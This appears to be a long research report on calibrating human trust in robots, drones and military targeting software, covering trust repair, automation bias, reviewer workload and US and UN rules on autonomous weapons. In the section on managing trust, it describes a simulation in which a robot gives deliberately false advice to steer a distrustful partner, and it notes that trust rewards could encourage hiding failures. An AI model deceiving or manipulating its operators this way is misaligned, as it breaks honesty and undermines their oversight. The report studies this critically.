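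In a third experiment, described in his thesis *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, Okamura (2020) had 32 people guide a drone along a 10-kilometre course. They could take over from the autopilot at any moment, so the system estimated their reliance from the previous 12 seconds of steering. People who got no messages strayed from the course by 3.51 metres on average, further than the autopilot did alone (2.72 metres) or people who always steered by hand (3.06 metres). With messages, the average was 2.39 metres. The effect of the messages narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the results suggest that poorly timed takeovers can make a person and a machine perform worse together than either does alone.

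All three experiments judged reliance by whether the person or the machine was more accurate, which can be the wrong test in a search. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scenes contain a survivor. Software finds 95% of survivors but flags 20% of the empty scenes, while an analyst finds 70% and flags 5%. The analyst is right about 95% of scenes and the software about 80%, so Okamura and Yamada's system would warn the team against using the software. But if missing a survivor is 100 times as bad as a wasted search, the software's mistakes do as much harm as 248 wasted searches, and the analyst's as much as about 350. Okamura proposed replacing accuracy with expected utility, which accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is, but he did not test this version.

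Cues that appear only when needed also give operators less to monitor than a constant display. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, which estimates how likely someone is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, and uses the difference to decide whether to show one.

### Repairing trust after a failure

Much of the research on changing trust is about restoring it after a robot has failed. The usual methods are to apologise, explain, promise to do better or deny responsibility. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of explanations for a wrong delivery. A short one was that the robot had mixed up the room numbers. A longer one was that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a member of staff had since cleaned the lens.

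In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how explaining a robot's delay affected trust in a firefighting game with 38 players. Halfway through, each player called a robot to help with a fire, and it did not come for 30 seconds. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10.

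| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"I'm busy"** | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| **Explanation** | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. The curtness of "I'm busy" may explain some of the difference. The recovery was justified in this game because the robot really was helping someone. But the players could not see that, so the same sentence from a robot stuck behind a door might have restored their trust just as well.

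Researchers disagree on when a repair message works best. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a review that found apologies more effective soon after a failure. But in Robinette and colleagues' virtual evacuation, an apology regained people's trust only when it came later, during the emergency. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that an explanation combined with an apology is among the more effective repairs. It also cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure.

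*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports from earlier research that a robot's words also lose their effect as its failures accumulate. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of people were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. The study recommends that after repeated errors a robot should switch to a safer fallback or ask a person to confirm its actions.

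That would often be better than winning back the operator's trust. In the worked example, an apology that raised trust from 0.50 back to 0.80 would have the same effect as 12 successes, even though the robot had not succeeded at anything.

Whether trust should recover depends on what caused the failure. If a smudged lens caused it and someone has cleaned the lens, the machine's earlier record is again a fair guide to its performance. If nobody knows the cause, an apology gives no reason to expect a better result next time. If smoke caused it, trust should stay low in smoke but need not fall elsewhere, and an explanation that named the smoke would help the operator tell these situations apart.

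### Aiming for enough trust

In July 2026, Webb and Hunt proposed that rescue teams aim for "satisficing" trust, meaning enough trust for the task at hand, instead of trying to restore trust after every failure. The amount needed changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little, so it might work alone. An unreliable drone flying near civilians would need far more trust than its reliability justifies, so a person should take over some or all control.

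Before a mission, the team would learn how its robots make decisions, report how much it trusts them, and agree when control should pass to a person. During the mission, the system would estimate the team's trust from signs such as how often people override a robot, and compare that estimate with the trust the current task requires. It could then try to raise trust, lower it by warning of a robot's limits, or reduce the trust required by giving a person more control. Afterwards, the team would use the mission's records to simulate what other choices might have achieved.

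Reducing the amount of trust needed is the most useful part of the proposal. Suppose a drone's reports are right 80% of the time, which is good enough for mapping a car park but not for declaring a collapsed flat empty. If the system raised the leader's trust to the level the second job requires, the leader would over-trust the drone. If a person checks the drone's pictures instead, the team can use the drone without trusting it more than its record supports. But checking takes someone's time, and steering a robot by hand also requires a working radio link.

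Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework as a whole. One of its possible measures of trust is how closely a person's movements match a robot's. In an earlier experiment with 22 people, Webb and colleagues found that this measure correlated with changes in trust, but they used an ultrasound tracking system in a prepared space of about 200 square metres. A collapsed building would not have this equipment. Webb and Hunt also acknowledge that a team meeting unfamiliar robots in an emergency could not carry out every step of the framework.

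### The least reliable robot and the highest trust

A simulation published in March 2026 seems to show that people may trust a bad robot more than a good one. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) programmed five simulated people and five simulated robots to work together for about 33 simulated hours. The simulated people followed set rules that changed their trust when they saw a robot succeed or fail, or when a robot sent them a message. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times.

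| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start (0 to 100) | Trust at end | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreliable robot** | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% |
| **Baseline** | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% |
| **High workload** | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | 50.9% |
| **Optimal** | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | 57.0% |
| **Trust recovery** | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% |

When Kalluri varied only reliability, simulated people trusted more reliable robots more. In a comparison where starting trust also differed, people with the least reliable robots ended with the highest trust, 73 out of 100, although only a third of tasks succeeded. Kalluri concluded that long experience with unreliable automation can inflate trust. But these people had started at 70, so their trust rose by only 3 points. Among people with the most reliable robots, trust started at 20 and rose by 18 points.

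Trust did not collapse in the simulation, even though the robots failed so often, because of the rules that Kalluri chose. Under the rules of the worked example, in which a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in a robot that is right 40% of the time would settle at about 18 out of 100. In both models, a failure affects trust more than a success does, but the models predict opposite outcomes for a similar robot.

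Researchers can use simulated people to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and to find situations worth testing on real teams. Simulation cannot establish that real operators would keep trusting a robot that fails most of the time. Kalluri compared the model with a large review of human studies, and only four of eight factors had a link with trust whose strength fell within the expected range.

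### A machine that does not know it is failing

A machine cannot warn people about a failure it has not detected, and this is the most serious objection to the approach. In the pothole experiments, the researchers controlled the storm and programmed the system to assume that people would do better than the software during it. In the chatbot loop that Ding and colleagues built, the initial estimate of the machine's reliability came from a general benchmark, and a human observer entered the evidence that changed that estimate.

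If a failure goes undetected, the loop could even push a careful operator toward the wrong decision. The Patriot software that classified a returning Tornado as a missile gave no sign that it was wrong. A loop that treated the classification as reliable would not have flagged the crew's trust in it as misplaced. If an operator had hesitated, the loop might have treated this as under-trust and offered more reasons to fire.

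The best reply is to estimate reliability from something other than the machine's own confidence. Okamura suggested calculating reliability from models of the sensors and the conditions. A drone could measure the smoke around it and look up how well its software did in similar smoke during tests. A team could also fly the drone over a heated dummy every hour, since failing to find the dummy would reveal a fault the drone had not reported. Neither check would protect against a decoy or a kind of damage nobody had thought to test for.

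A separate monitor would also make mistakes. Suppose a drone's camera is faulty on 10 of 100 missions, and the monitor detects 8 of these faults but also gives a warning on 9 of the 90 good missions. Fewer than half of its 17 warnings would be right. The absence of a warning would be more reliable, since only 2 of the other 83 missions would have a faulty camera. But operators who came to rely on the monitor when it gave no warning might check the drone less carefully and miss the two faults that the monitor had missed.

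### Managing trust or manipulating people

A system that can predict how people will react to its advice can also use those predictions to steer them. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) showed how this could happen in a simulated reconnaissance mission. A robot scanned each site for threats and advised a simulated partner on whether to wear protective gear. Its goal was to finish quickly while keeping the partner safe.

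A partner who distrusted the robot ignored its advice in one version of the simulation and did the opposite in the other. At a trust level of 0.2, this second partner follows the advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80% of the time. If the robot detects a threat, the partner will therefore wear the gear 20% of the time when the robot recommends it and 80% of the time when the robot recommends going without, so false advice protects the partner better. It also lowers trust further when the threat turns out to be real, which makes the partner's next reaction easier to predict. Deception served the robot's goal, although the robot had not learned to prefer lying for its own sake.

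Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for actions that increased trust, with more weight early in the mission. This worked with little loss of performance because, in their simulation, the robot could gain trust only by giving advice that proved right. A real robot might also gain trust with a well-timed apology or by not mentioning a failure, so the same reward could encourage a different kind of manipulation. The simulation provides no evidence that real operators do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends.

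Designers could instead limit what the system is allowed to adjust. It might choose when to show a warning, how much detail to give and when to hand over control, but it would always have to report its actual estimate of the danger. That would rule out the false advice in the simulation, though a system could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to show.

Operators should also know that something is monitoring them. Okamura designed his monitor so that users would be unaware of it, and argued that the question of trusting it would then not arise. But users who follow its warnings are still relying on it, and they cannot question a source they do not know about. He suggested that future research could make the monitor visible. If it also recorded every message and the sensor readings behind it, investigators could check after a mission whether its messages to the operator were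 true.

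## Can training, procedures and rules prevent misplaced reliance?

If a machine cannot detect its own failures, the people using it have to catch them. Training can make people check more carefully, but the clearest evidence for this comes from small experiments on people who were neither soldiers nor rescuers. Procedures can give reviewers more time and better evidence, although both may delay decisions that save lives. The main US directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, but sets no standard for how many of a machine's errors people must catch.

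### Training people to expect errors

Explaining a machine's errors can make people trust it more. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants knew an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Hearing why the aid might go wrong still increased their trust in it. Perhaps the explanation made the errors seem excusable without helping participants recognise the next one. A briefing for a drone crew should therefore name the conditions, such as thick smoke or concrete, in which the crew should not believe a report that nobody is there.

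Teaching people about automation bias itself has worked better, but only against one kind of error. In a simulated flight task, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that such training reduced errors of commission, in which people followed a wrong instruction, but not errors of omission, in which they missed a problem that the automation had failed to report. A wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question. This training may therefore do least for search teams, whose worst error is to miss a survivor when the drone gives no alert.

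Practice with a machine that fails seems to reduce misplaced reliance more than a warning that it might fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with software that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the software could be wrong, while the others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen failures checked more of the plant's readings before accepting a diagnosis, but still not all the readings they should have. The study was too small to establish how many wrong decisions the extra checking would prevent. The result fits Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that people caught more failures when a machine's reliability kept changing.

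Trainers could hide heated dummies under tarpaulins, timber and concrete, then show a search drone's crew which ones the software missed. The crew would learn that the software can fail and under which materials it does. But people who see a failure in every fifth exercise may expect too many in the field and start rejecting correct reports, so trainers should score how crews handle both correct and incorrect reports.

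Long experience can reduce misplaced reliance or increase it, depending on what people have experience of. Radiologists who had read mammograms for years were better able to judge the images themselves, and wrong suggestions misled them less often than they misled beginners. But people who work with one reliable machine for years mainly learn that checking it is a waste of time. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

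A comparison of trained and untrained groups cannot show that training made the difference. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than members of the public, but they were also better at the task and had chosen a military career. To isolate the effect of training, an army would have to randomly assign similar soldiers to different kinds of training, then test them months later on new recommendations. Suppose training reduces the share of wrong recommendations that people follow from 18% to 8%, roughly the gap between the public and the cadets. If each person faces one wrong recommendation, the trial needs about 180 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few rescue services could spare that many people, but several could run a trial together.

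The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new AI curriculum for US national security staff within 120 days. The curriculum must cover what AI can do, its limitations and the rules for using it. The order does not mention practice with systems that fail, although the evidence for that kind of training is better.

### Judging first and checking independently

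People who record their own judgment before seeing the machine's may still abandon it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert abandoned an independent assessment for the AI's answer. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38.

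Recording the first judgment is still useful, because it shows when someone changed their mind after seeing the machine's advice. A targeting cell could send every such case to another reviewer. In the pathology experiment, the reviewer would have checked 12% of the estimates, including all 38 in which someone had abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's advice.

A second reviewer needs separate evidence, or at least must not know what the machine and the first reviewer concluded. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation had not reported. Suppose two reviewers would each approve 20% of wrong targets, and both must agree. If they judge independently, they approve 4% of wrong targets together. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision in half of cases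 and judges independently in the rest, they approve 12%.

Requiring more reviewers to agree also blocks more correct decisions. If each reviewer would reject 10% of correct targets, two independent reviewers who must both approve will reject 19% of them. A search team should instead let either reviewer order a search, and require both to agree before crossing a building off its list.

### How many decisions can a reviewer make?

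Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 20 people share the reviews equally. Each person gets 50 proposals and has 28.8 minutes for each, if they work all 24 hours without a break. The table shows how quickly that time shrinks.

| Working arrangement | Time for each review |
|---|---|
| **24 hours of continuous reviewing** | 28.8 minutes |
| **12-hour shifts** | 14.4 minutes |
| **12-hour shifts, a third of the time on other duties** | 9.6 minutes |
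| **The same, with two reviewers for every proposal** | 4.8 minutes |

Commanders could limit how many proposals each person reviews, based on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes half an hour and each person has eight hours a day for reviewing, 20 people can check 320 proposals a day. Checking 1,000 a day would take 63 people. A limit of two decisions an hour per person forces commanders to choose between more reviewers and fewer strikes. Without it, they might reach 1,000 targets by letting checks get shorter.

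Reviewers can be rushed even when their average workload is manageable, because forty proposals may arrive in ten minutes and one ambiguous building may take a whole afternoon to review. A limit therefore works only if proposals are held until they are reviewed, and if reviewers can spend longer on one without hurrying the next.

More time may not stop people from deferring to the machine, but it may make their errors smaller. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts give up correct judgments more often, but when they followed wrong AI advice under pressure, their estimates were much further off. The benefit of more time may not carry over to targeting, because an estimated percentage can be slightly wrong, while a strike on the wrong building is a complete failure.

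Waiting does little harm when the target is a fixed site, but it can be fatal when a missile is in flight or someone under rubble is running out of air.

### When to switch the machine off

Crews can decide before an operation what would make them stop relying on a machine. The trigger might be smoke thicker than in any test, a lost data link, an unchecked software update, or a change in air traffic. An air-defence unit that set its system to automatic for mass missile attacks could agree to switch modes once most of the traffic is friendly aircraft. A tired operator then wouldn't have to argue for the switch during a battle.

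A team can also use error counts to decide when to stop relying on a system. Suppose drone software was wrong about 5% of scenes in tests. A team checks 20 of its reports by other means and agrees to stop using the software if four or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, the team has only a 1.6% chance of stopping unnecessarily. If dust has raised the rate to 25%, the chance of stopping is 77%. The team has to check some places that the drone marked as empty, or it will count only false alarms and not misses.

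Switching the machine off is safer only if people can do the job better without it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 taking off by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck. Manual corrections make a crash more likely, so the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick and monitor the launch. Crews also need to practise the manual method, since their skills fade while the machine does the work.

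### Stopping after grave harm

Some failures come to light only after people have died. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposed that the US Congress require the military to suspend a targeting system in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent body would review the data and the approval process, and the government would publicly explain the system's role. Hudson compared this to how software teams stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality.

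The United States did not follow such a rule after the Minab strike. According to Hudson, the Pentagon made Maven a formal, long-term programme in March 2026, while the investigation was still under way.

Suspending the software would not by itself have corrected the database that listed the school as a military site, so the review also has to cover the data and the commanders' decisions. An enemy might fabricate evidence of civilian deaths to trigger a suspension. Limiting the suspension to comparable missions reduces that danger, because a failure in planning strikes on buildings would not shut down missile defence.

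Rescue services could use a similar rule. If rescuers find a survivor in a building that a drone had marked as empty, they should immediately search the other buildings that the drone cleared under the same conditions. A review can come later, because anyone else the drone missed may not have long to live.

### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. If the weapon is "operator-supervised", a person can stop it before the damage becomes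 unacceptable. Only a "semi-autonomous" weapon requires an operator to select the targets.

The requirements on training and displays are more specific. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it. They must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Displays must show the system's status, make clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In 2003, an officer who did not know, or had forgotten, what mode his batteries were in gave an order that unintentionally released a Patriot missile.

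Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, and target equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt, although operators of this kind of system have failed to stop mistaken shots. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

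The directive covers neither unarmed vehicles nor other systems that are not weapons, so it excludes search drones and seems to exclude software such as Maven, which recommends targets while another system fires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. A less drastic proposal, in a House defence bill, would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to attack, Hudson reports.

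These requirements come from the January 2023 version of the directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego had warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a rapid revision could compress testing or curtail human judgment, and had asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was achievable if the changes were modest.

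Officials have described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the 2023 text allows weapons that select and attack targets while a person only supervises. A Senate bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels either.

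A stricter rule could require evidence that operators catch errors. Testers might insert wrong recommendations at the pace expected in combat and require operators to reject at least 95% of them. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 59 rejections in a row would show this with 95% confidence. Operators would also have to accept a minimum share of correct recommendations, since anyone could pass the first test by rejecting everything.

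### International commitments

The United States launched a legally non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, quotes its statement that people who use military AI should have enough training to understand it and "make context-informed judgments". Kahn reports that both the declaration and the draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons mention automation bias. A government can still promise training without showing that it works.

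The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By November 2025, 46 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. Governments still disagreed about what to require of the people using the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a meeting in early 2026 at which some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit systems that were unpredictable or did not allow meaningful or "context-appropriate" human control.

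The expert group's chair told a United Nations (2026) meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) described the result as an agreement among 128 states on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. The convention's Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, was to decide the next step. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

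For now, countries use similar phrases that may set different requirements. The Cove lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, and "meaningful human control" for a group of 42 states. An operator with 20 seconds to approve a target might meet the first two requirements, depending on who decides what is appropriate, but would have trouble meeting the third.

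### Does human approval protect anyone?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, defends human decisions in close combat. He describes a 2009 firefight in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. But he argues that a machine cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, because that requires understanding intent and context. He also took responsibility for the decision, which a machine cannot do.

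Ramos's own example shows that human judgment can fail even when several sources agree, but it does not show whether a machine would have failed more often. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. The Patriot shootdowns are a reason for caution there too, because software can still mistake a returning aircraft in an orderly flight corridor for a missile.

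Critics argue that human approval is often a formality. Hudson writes that people are not exercising meaningful judgment if they see only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. Kahn thinks that putting a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security". Enemark applies the argument to fighter pilots who may have to supervise up to five armed drones while flying their own aircraft. A pilot with no time to check may have no choice but to accept a drone's target, which Enemark does not regard as genuine trust.

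Even people with skill and authority may approve a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of them. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them followed the advice, although their cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, a quarter shut down the wrong engine. Pilots made the final decision with both checklists, so the difference lay in how they reached it.

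One response is to redesign oversight. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgments must remain human. In British targeting, for example, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still divide an alliance or anger people whose help the military needs. Leaving the policy question to a person helps only if that person has enough time to answer it.

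Another idea is to speed up the human with a brain-computer interface. Enemark rejects this for pilots who supervise drones, arguing that it would weaken their moral agency and undermine the protection that the laws of war give a captured pilot.

Requiring human approval can also lead to deaths by delaying or blocking correct decisions. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 right shots and 10 wrong ones. A reviewer stops 8 of the wrong shots, but rejects 5% of the right ones or approves them too late. Approval then prevents 8 wrong shots but loses 50 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong shot is more than 6.25 times as bad as a lost right one. It would be worthwhile if shooting down a friendly aircraft is 20 times as bad as letting an enemy aircraft pass, but not if each lost shot lets through a missile that kills as many people as a wrong shot would.

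Rules should probably require human approval for whichever action does more harm when it is wrong, which is usually firing in an air strike and abandoning a building in a rescue. Requiring a rescue leader to approve every search adds delay to save a few wasted hours, but requiring approval to abandon a building may save someone's life.

### Who is to blame?

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak kind, the operator follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that was within reach. In the strong kind, the operator has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They associate weak bias with negligence. They describe strong bias as deference and object to it because it compromises the operator's duty to exercise human judgment.

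A mistake counts as automation bias only if the evidence against it was accessible in practice. If an analyst could have found the truth only by searching ten databases in 20 seconds, the mistake does not qualify. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to reports of very short reviews in Gaza. They argue that if the reviewers did not have enough time to check, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias. The responsibility would then lie mainly with whoever set the pace.

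| What happened | Classification | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator had time to open a recent image but did not** | Weak automation bias | The operator's care, and what training taught about checking |
| **The operator saw a playground in the image and still approved the target** | Strong automation bias | Why the operator gave the machine more weight |
| **The operator had no image, or no time to open it** | Neither | The data, the workload and the orders |

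The published evidence does not show which row describes the people who approved the Minab strike. The crew that shot down the Tornado may belong in the last row, because the RAF board found that they had little access to evidence against the software's classification. Jovchevski and colleagues, however, count the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias.

People may also defer to a machine because they fear the consequences of disagreeing with it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted a tool for predicting reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. A targeting analyst might likewise expect more trouble for rejecting a valid target than for approving an invalid one that the software recommended. Training in scepticism would not help much, because this analyst already doubts the software.

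It can be unfair to call deference a bias just because the machine turned out to be wrong. An unsure pathologist acts sensibly by adopting the answer of a system that is usually more accurate, even though some of these changes will make the diagnosis worse. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on whether trust matches the system's abilities, regardless of how confident the person is. Their example is a loan officer who knows that an AI was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, but accepts its rejection of such an applicant.

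That reply shows that confidence does not excuse every case of deference, but the outcome is still not a good test of blame. The loan officer is at fault because he knew about the weakness when he decided. Investigators should therefore ask what the operator knew and could have checked at the time, whether or not the decision turned out well.

There is some evidence that the label "AI" alone can override people's judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game in which Klingbeil and colleagues had people choose whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The result shows that strong automation bias can occur, but the stakes were small, so it does not show how common such bias is in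 war.

### Limiting what the machine may do

Commanders can depend less on an operator's trust by restricting where, when and against what a system may act. Enemark lists limits on a system's operating time, range and types of target. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator. Summers notes that automated air defences already work within a narrow range of conditions that people have set in advance.

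Such limits can make a detector more trustworthy without changing its software or crew, because they change what it examines. In the earlier air-defence example, where half of the aircraft were hostile, the detector's alarms were correct slightly less often than needed to justify firing. Suppose commanders let it fire only in a zone they have closed to friendly traffic, where nine in ten aircraft are hostile. Its alarms are then correct 99.4% of the time.

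Tighter limits might have saved the Tornado. Narrower criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, based only on Iraq's weapons, might have excluded a returning jet. A ban on automatic fire along the published return route would have been another safeguard, but an enemy who discovered the route could fly along it, and a damaged friendly aircraft might stray outside it.

Limits also depend on the information people use to set them. A rule that allowed strikes only on listed military sites would not have protected the school in Minab, because the school was on the list. Limits still help because planners can usually take days to check a boundary or a list, whereas a crew may have less than a minute to judge a single track. Planners have to keep checking, since a zone that was empty last week may now be full of refugees.

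A search team could rely on a drone alone to rule out open fields in good weather, but never collapsed buildings, where it is more likely to have missed someone. Under this rule, nobody has to decide in the middle of the night whether to trust a drone's report that a collapsed building is empty. The report can help the team choose where to dig first, but the team must still search the building.
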